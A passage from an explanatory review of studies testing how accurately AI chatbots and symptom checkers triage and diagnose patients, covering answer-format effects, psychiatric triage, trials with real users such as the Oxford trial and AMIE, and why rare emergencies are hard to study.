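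The number of missed emergencies also depends on which answers the physicians accepted as correct. For twelve of the 30 scenarios, including appendicitis, bleeding in the upper gut and a suspected blood clot in the leg, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health gave one of those two answers 99.5% of the time. If it answered C for both a patient with possible appendicitis and the patient with asthma, only the asthma answer would count as a missed emergency.

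### The effect of examination findings and test results

Objective findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the gain varied greatly with urgency:

| Correct advice | Without findings | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| Doctor within weeks | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| Emergency department now | 53.1% | 43.8% |

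The home-care cases were a sore throat, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding. Without findings, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 61 of 64 answers. Some of that caution was reasonable, because normal results are part of what makes it safe to stay at home with blood in the urine, and the team removed the results without changing the correct answer. The 4.7% accuracy therefore makes the model look worse at judging minor illness than it was. Missing findings do not explain all the errors, though, because the model over-triaged the rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 answers across the versions with and without findings.

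For the emergencies, the difference between 53.1% and 43.8% is three answers out of 32, which could easily be chance. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory values, and the model's explanations cited normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring. These numbers may have led the model to underrate the urgency of a diagnosis that is an emergency in itself.

Other systems may use such findings better. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 questions to OpenEvidence, an AI service for physicians that looks up published medical evidence. It under-triaged emergencies in 25% of answers when the case included no findings and in none when it did, or 12.5% overall. On home-care cases it was as cautious as ChatGPT Health, over-triaging 68.0%. It declined to choose a triage level in 65 answers,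 all on less urgent cases without findings.

### The same vignettes in four formats

People who consult a chatbot do not normally ask it to answer with a single letter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much requiring a single-letter answer affected the result. In their first experiment, five models were right 70.1% of the time when they answered naturally worded messages freely, and 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions like those of the original study. On an asthma case, three of the models each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer freely, but in at most 6 of 25 when they had to give a letter.

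But the team had written those 17 scenarios with the help of language models and had changed several things at once. For a stricter test, they gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats. A physician checked that the versions in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
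|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Natural wording slightly lowered accuracy when the models answered in free text, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim in an earlier version of their paper that natural interaction improves triage. The best format combined natural wording with a required letter answer, so requiring a letter helped here, although it had caused most of the failures in the earlier asthma test.

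The last column again covers only the patients with asthma and ketoacidosis, each described with and without findings. With the original prompt, 8 of 48 answers (17%) were wrong, all on the asthma attack described without findings. ChatGPT Health's pooled error rate was also 17%, but this is a coincidence, because the pooled rate includes the four textbook emergencies. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four vignettes in their plain variant.

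Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had received a C, but none advised waiting a day or two. They advised being seen the same day, and often going to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. A C makes this advice look worse than it was, because the four-letter scale has no level for "today". Counting same-day advice as good enough would reduce the 50% under-triage rate to zero, but that would be too generous, since a patient with ketoacidosis could lose important hours looking for an appointment.

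About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. In real use, the patient could reply. The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case, although three physicians had set that label.

This experiment doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was unavailable in their region, and they left out the other 15 variants. Each format also produced a new answer, so they could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

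*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that format mattered across many more cases. Twenty emergency physicians rated most of its 914 cases, which include the 45 vignettes from 2015 and those of the ChatGPT Health study. The team tested 12 models on the 527 cases with a single agreed level of urgency, half of them emergencies. All 12 over-triaged less and under-triaged more when they replied in conversation than when they chose a letter. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model with letters, under-triaged 7% of cases in that format and 26% in conversation. In emergencies, the models often opened with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and gave the reasons to go to hospital only later, so a worried reader might stop before reaching them.

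With letters, the models' error rates on emergencies ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B. On home-care cases they ranged from 13% to 84%, and most models found minor illness harder. The 2015 vignettes were the hardest of the three vignette sets, with an average accuracy of 59.6%. The physicians also found them difficult. Based on Linzmayer and colleagues' counts, the panel seems to have settled on a single level for only four of the 15 cases that the 2015 audit had placed in its middle group.

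Strict answer formats can also make a score meaningless. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented fever cases set in Nigerian primary care. Two models scored 1.0% and 0.5% for accuracy because their replies lacked the required code words. Both still received perfect safety scores, because the scoring program did not count an unreadable reply as sending an emergency patient home.

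### Psychiatric cases and the threshold for urgency

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to users at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios, each written with and without objective findings, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave no laboratory results but in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the results were irrelevant to the risk.

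Chatbots did better when the task was to judge how soon a psychiatric patient needed help. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 vignettes on problems including suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. A language model wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked each one. In 23 of 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots under-triaged the case, each time by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the answers cover only 28 different emergencies.

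Accuracy was 94.4% on emergencies, 52.4% on urgent cases, 46.2% on routine cases and 19.6% on intermediate cases, which needed an assessment within a week. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and nine of the 15 chatbots scored lower than that on intermediate cases. This pattern of accuracy is nearly the reverse of ChatGPT Health's. Of the 786 errors, 763 rated the case as more urgent than it was.

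The chatbots mostly ranked the cases correctly by urgency but set their thresholds too low, so they tended to rate cases as more urgent than they were. Such errors are fairly easy to correct. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated an adjustment for each chatbot and tested it on newly written messages about the same patients. The adjustments improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, but they have not yet been shown to work on new patients.

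Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and any two agreed only 63.1% of the time. They agreed less often on the middle urgency levels than on the highest and lowest, so some of the chatbots' errors on intermediate cases may be reasonable differences of opinion. But the chatbots' under-triage rate was higher, at 8.1%, on vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies.

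Free-text answers did not increase under-triage here, and the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies. The researchers asked the chatbots for one sentence that included the timing of any assessment, which probably limited the conditional advice that had complicated scoring on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The messages were also unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

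A language model cannot be expected to know a telephone triage service's own thresholds. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested GPT-5.2 on 566 invented call notes with 14 possible levels of care. On its own, the model matched the reference answer in 47% of cases and chose too urgent a level in 44%. Accuracy rose to 95% when the team had the model answer the questions in a nurses' guideline and used the most urgent "yes" to set the level of care. This method is close to the decision tree behind England's 111 line, with a language model reading the notes.

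On 50 of those notes, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. The test suited the system because the guideline's publishers had written each note to fit one of the guideline's questions. An answer counted as correct if it followed the guideline, whether or not that was best for the patient.

### Deciding before the conversation is over

Few of these studies can show whether a physician would have done better. For ChatGPT Health, OpenEvidence, the four-format experiment and AcuityBench, physicians set or checked the reference answers but were not tested against the models. The psychiatric study used its clinicians' ratings as a second set of reference answers, and the telephone study compared models with nurses.

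A September 2026 study did compare models directly with three expert clinicians. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, used conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in an emergency department, most of which language models had generated from real records. The reader saw the conversation in stages and could either assign one of five levels of urgency or wait for more. The score was

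agreement = 1 − (total penalty for the actual answers ÷ total penalty expected by chance)

where the penalty for an answer is the square of its distance from the correct level. Confusing level 1, the most urgent, with level 2 costs 1 point, and confusing it with level 5 costs 16. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0.

On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94, while the six models scored between 0.01 and 0.30. After the opening exchange, most models committed to an answer within the first half of the remaining conversation, whereas the clinicians tended to wait. The scores are overall figures, so they do not show whether the clinicians' lead was larger on urgent cases.

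Waiting alone would not have helped the models much. When Srirag and colleagues made them give a triage level at every stage of the conversation, the models did no better at the end than after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the results, but deleting later ones made almost no difference. The models could still pick out warning signs from the later turns, but in the four whose probabilities the team could inspect, the probability assigned to the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

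The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution. Agreement above 0.9 is surprisingly high for a judgement on which professionals often differ, and the generated conversations may have contained cues that experienced clinicians recognise easily. The team also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main test, although switching it on did not help the larger models. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete written record instead of a conversation, so a test on complete records would have made them look much better.

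Every model in that study under-triaged the most urgent patients, and a test on real records found the same weakness. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools based on language models on 10,030 emergency department cases. The better tool matched the recorded level in 57.5% of cases, but it under-triaged 67.1% of the patients recorded as level 1, nearly always placing them at level 2. The other tool, which had extra rules, under-triaged 85.1% of level 1 patients and placed 45.1% at level 3 or a less urgent level. These patients were already in hospital, so the error is less dangerous than advice to stay at home. But level 1 patients need life-saving treatment immediately, and even a short wait could harm them.

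## Tests with real users and patients

In nearly all the studies so far, the symptoms came from a researcher, a physician or a computer program. Real users decide what to mention, and they may leave out an important detail or misunderstand the advice they get.

### Emergency patients using Ada

In autumn 2019, Hamish Fraser's team at Brown University gave Ada to 40 patients waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department, none of them critically ill. The patients answered Ada's questions on a tablet before a doctor saw them, and neither they nor their doctors saw the results. Three emergency physicians later read the same answers and made their own diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (2022) compares Ada's diagnoses and the physicians' with the hospital's for the 30 patients with usable data.

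Ada's first diagnosis matched the hospital's for 30% of patients, compared with an average of 47% for the physicians. One of Ada's first three diagnoses matched for 63%, compared with 69% for the physicians. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 30 patients. The physicians could read only the answers to Ada's questions, so they might have done better if they had asked their own.

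The scoring was generous to both sides. The hospital recorded an average of 2.5 diagnoses per patient, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any one of them. "Heart attack" also counted as correct for patients with chest pain whom the hospital had tested for one, even if the test was negative.

At least two of the three physicians considered Ada's triage advice too risky for 5 of 37 patients (14%, 95% interval roughly 6% to 28%). Ada sometimes gave more urgent advice for a disease lower on its list, and counting that advice reduces the number of patients from five to two. None of the five came to harm in the department.

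Fraser's team did not split these results by urgency, but summarised a Canadian study that did so for another tool. Among 281 hospital patients, that tool recognised all ten emergencies and 90% of urgent cases, but only 52% of routine cases and 29% of those suitable for home care. With only ten emergencies, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The 2015 audit also found that accuracy fell as urgency fell. The Canadian team excluded many patients who entered a different complaint from the one in their record, which probably made the tool look better, since real users sometimes describe the wrong problem.

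### Actors on the telephone

In *Exploratory study*, a French study by Abensur Vuillaume, Turpinier and colleagues (2023), physicians could ask their own questions. The team wrote 220 cases, five for each of 44 diseases that their panel considered common in unscheduled care. The diseases ranged from colds to aortic dissection. In late 2021, a trained actor played each case twice, once for an unnamed symptom checker and once for an experienced emergency physician on a conference call. If the script did not contain an answer, the actor said "I don't know".

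| | Symptom checker | Emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis correct | 30% | 81% |
| Main or secondary diagnosis correct | 52% | 92% |
| Correctly judged whether the case was a life-threatening emergency | 71% | 96% |

The physicians led by 51 points on the main diagnosis, compared with 38 in 2016. Longer interviews do not explain the gap, because the median was two minutes for both. Missing diseases do not explain it either. The tool did not cover four of the diseases, but leaving out the 20 cases of those diseases would raise its accuracy only to about 34%.

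The symptom checker did better than the physicians on four diseases, including asthma attacks and bladder infections, but with five cases per disease this could easily be chance. The paper reports results by disease, not by urgency. Because it covers a single tool from 2021, it is better evidence of how well physicians can diagnose by telephone than of how well symptom checkers can diagnose.

### The Oxford trial

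Language models can hold a conversation, which might help users explain what is wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. They ran the trial between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a bleed around the brain, a blood clot in the lungs, gallstones and a common cold, and agreed on which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Naming any condition on their combined list counted as correct.

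Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

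| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

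The first three rows show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario and in 69% when a participant described it. Participants then named one in fewer than 35%. The rate therefore fell by about 26 points when participants described the scenario, and by at least another 34 points between the models' suggestions and the participants' own answers.

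Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out the pain's location, severity and frequency. Two others described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person received advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

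The models' suggestions were also hard to use. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using language models, and it named one in roughly 47% of answers. All the groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

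The fall from 95% to under 35% probably overstates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and a model asked for every relevant condition is likely to name more than the average of 1.3 that participants named. The results for the level of care avoid this problem because everyone had to choose a single answer. Average accuracy there fell less, from 56% to under 44%, and the fall for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

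The participants were also acting out a written scenario, so the trial tested the conversation without actual illness. Someone with a bleed around the brain does not have to remember from a page that the pain was sudden, and can answer questions that no script covers. That person also has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. But real patients may be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type, and nobody has written out their symptoms clearly for them. It is unclear whether they would do better or worse overall.

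The trial also cannot show whether physicians' lead depends on urgency or commonness, because it tested no physicians and its scenarios were mostly about common conditions. Bean and colleagues warn that the results might differ for rare ones. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. His claim is plausible, but it draws on this trial and the ChatGPT Health study, neither of which compared a model with clinicians treating patients.

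Developers often replace human participants with a second language model that plays the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants had. Their performance on a given scenario was also unrelated to how well people did on it. These results are a reason to be cautious about the tests in earlier sections that relied on simulated patients or generated conversations.

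### Letting the model lead the interview

If users leave out important symptoms, the model can ask for them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google tested this on people with real symptoms in *SymptomAI* (2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had to ask for more information, using either standard medical questions or questions they chose themselves.

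The chatbots that led the interview were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. They included the right diagnosis in their top five in 72% to 78% of cases. Following a standard list of questions made no significant difference.

Family physicians read the chatbot conversations of 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from their own doctor, and listed possible diagnoses for each. The chatbot's list alone contained the right diagnosis about 2.6 times as often as the physician's list alone did. Chatbots and physicians did similarly well when the physicians felt confident, and the chatbots' advantage came from the other conversations.

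This reverses the French result, and the main reason may be that the French physicians ran their own interviews while these physicians read someone else's. The newer software surely mattered too. The reference diagnoses are weak because participants reported them without medical records, and some had received them before the chat began. A person who already knows they have sinusitis is likely to describe it well, which would help both the chatbot and the physicians.

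A better interview can prevent the first loss in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what the user took from it, so their accuracy figures don't measure the second loss, in which people were shown the right answer and did not use it.

### AI history-taking before a medical visit

The most thorough test in a clinic is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician then saw the patient as usual, with access to the conversation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. It has since appeared in *The Lancet*, according to Hits Radio's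 *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each final diagnosis from the patient's record. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had ranked the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56%, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%.

No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of these patients. For many of them, the final diagnosis was the treating physician's conclusion, possibly reached after reading AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be somewhat higher for the 52 than for the 46 patients with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

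Other physicians compared AMIE's list with the treating physician's without knowing which was which. They rated the two as equal for 67 patients, preferred the physician's for 18 and AMIE's for 13. The treating physicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record. Cutting both lists to the length of the shorter one, usually theirs, also helped them somewhat. Their treatment plans were more practical and better value than AMIE's.

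A supervising physician watched every conversation by video link and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The supervisor spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. Even with no safety stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%.

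The clinic's staff had already sent anyone who needed emergency care elsewhere, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient. Unusual illnesses were also underrepresented. A catch-all category of rare and complex diagnoses made up 8% of the sample but 20.5% of the clinic's urgent visits over the same months. If AMIE were 30 points less accurate on such cases, restoring their normal share would lower its overall accuracy by only about 4 points. But the sample included only eight of these patients, too few to show how accurate AMIE was on them.

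Studies in virtual clinics have been larger. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 video visits from the summer of 2024 in which patients had first answered an AI system's questions. The system's diagnosis and treatment advice agreed with the physician's in 56.8% of visits. Physician reviewers rated the AI's advice better in 20.8% of visits and the treating physician's better in 11.3%. They thought the AI was better at spotting critical red flags and the treating physicians were better at adapting to new information that came up during the visit.

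The reviewers knew which advice came from the AI, and K Health funded the study of its own system, according to Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* The sample also left out every visit in which the system's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. It covered only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, so it included few of the complaints that a rare emergency might cause.

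The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and at the top in 60.9%. The review points out that the clinicians could see the list before they decided, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If the AI suggested a harmless cause for a dangerous symptom and the clinician accepted it, the visit would count as a success.

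A similar problem affects *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a prospective study from Riyadh. A consultant reviewed only the cases in which ChatGPT and the emergency physician chose different triage levels, so if both chose the same wrong level, the mistake would have gone unnoticed. A research assistant also collected and entered the information, so patients did not talk to ChatGPT themselves.

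### Why these studies say little about rare emergencies

An emergency that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 visits would turn up about five times in 10,000. If an AI system recognised four of the five, its measured accuracy would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the system is dangerous or excellent.

| Study | Visits or conversations | Expected cases at 1 in 2,000 |
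|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | 98 | 0.05 |
| AI intake before video visits | 461 | 0.2 |
| SymptomAI | 13,917 | 7 |
| Virtual primary care | 102,059 | 51 |

The Boston study would have had only about a 5% chance of including any such patient, even if the clinic's staff had not screened out emergencies.

At that rate, it would take 120,000 visits to collect the roughly 60 cases needed to measure such an accuracy to within 10 percentage points. Comparing an AI system with physicians would take many more. If physicians recognise 90% of these emergencies and the system 80%, and each patient is assessed by only one of them, a study would need about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting those cases would take some 800,000 visits.

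Researchers can reduce the number of visits they need by pooling diseases. Twenty emergencies that each occur in 1 of 2,000 visits add up to 1 visit in 100, so 10,000 visits would yield about 100 cases. But the result would be an average across the diseases, which could hide the fact that a system recognises 19 of them and always misses the other.

Finding out who had the disease is also hard. If the AI and the physician both miss an emergency, the patient may go to another hospital or die at home, and the clinic's record would still list a harmless diagnosis.

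### Ways to study more emergencies

One solution is to recruit where emergencies are more common. Fraser's team chose an emergency department because a study of people at home would have needed a very large sample to include enough acutely ill patients. But people in an emergency department have already decided that something is seriously wrong, so this approach misses the people who most need good advice, such as those who mistake a heart attack for indigestion and stay at home.

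False alarms also look less troublesome in an enriched sample. Suppose a system recognises 90% of emergencies and wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of other patients. If one patient in five has an emergency, 69% of its alarms are correct, but if one in 2,000 does, only about 1 alarm in 220 is correct. Studies of enriched samples need to report the rates of missed emergencies and false alarms separately, so that others can recalculate the results for ordinary users.

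Using actors also lets researchers include rare emergencies, because they can write as many cases as they like. The French study had five aortic dissections among its 220 cases, far more than 220 real callers would have produced. Google has since used actors to compare a video version of AMIE with primary care physicians, and evaluators rated its diagnostic accuracy favourably. But studies with actors share a weakness with vignettes, which is that someone has to script the illness in advance.

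Researchers can also start from the records of patients whose diagnosis is already known, as in the earlier test of o1 on 76 emergency patients. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested four physicians and several AI agents on the records of 400 emergency visits for chest pain, a high-risk complaint. The best agent had a dangerous-miss rate of 22.4%. Two of the physicians had rates of about 26%, while a third missed half. Whether AI looked safer therefore depended on which physician it was compared with. The physicians were reading machine-translated records in an unfamiliar program, which may have lowered their scores.

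This method overcomes the shortage of cases but loses the patient's own account, because a record contains only what a clinician asked and thought worth writing down. Saved conversations would keep that account. The 102,059 virtual visits, for example, should include about 51 patients with a condition that occurs once in 2,000. Researchers could mix those patients' opening conversations with several hundred chosen at random, and have physicians and a current AI system assess them all without knowing the outcomes. The physicians would still be unable to ask their own questions, and the team would need hospital and death records to find the patients whose condition everyone had missed.

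A large trial could compare the two under more natural conditions. In 2026, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reported that Google was still running a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.
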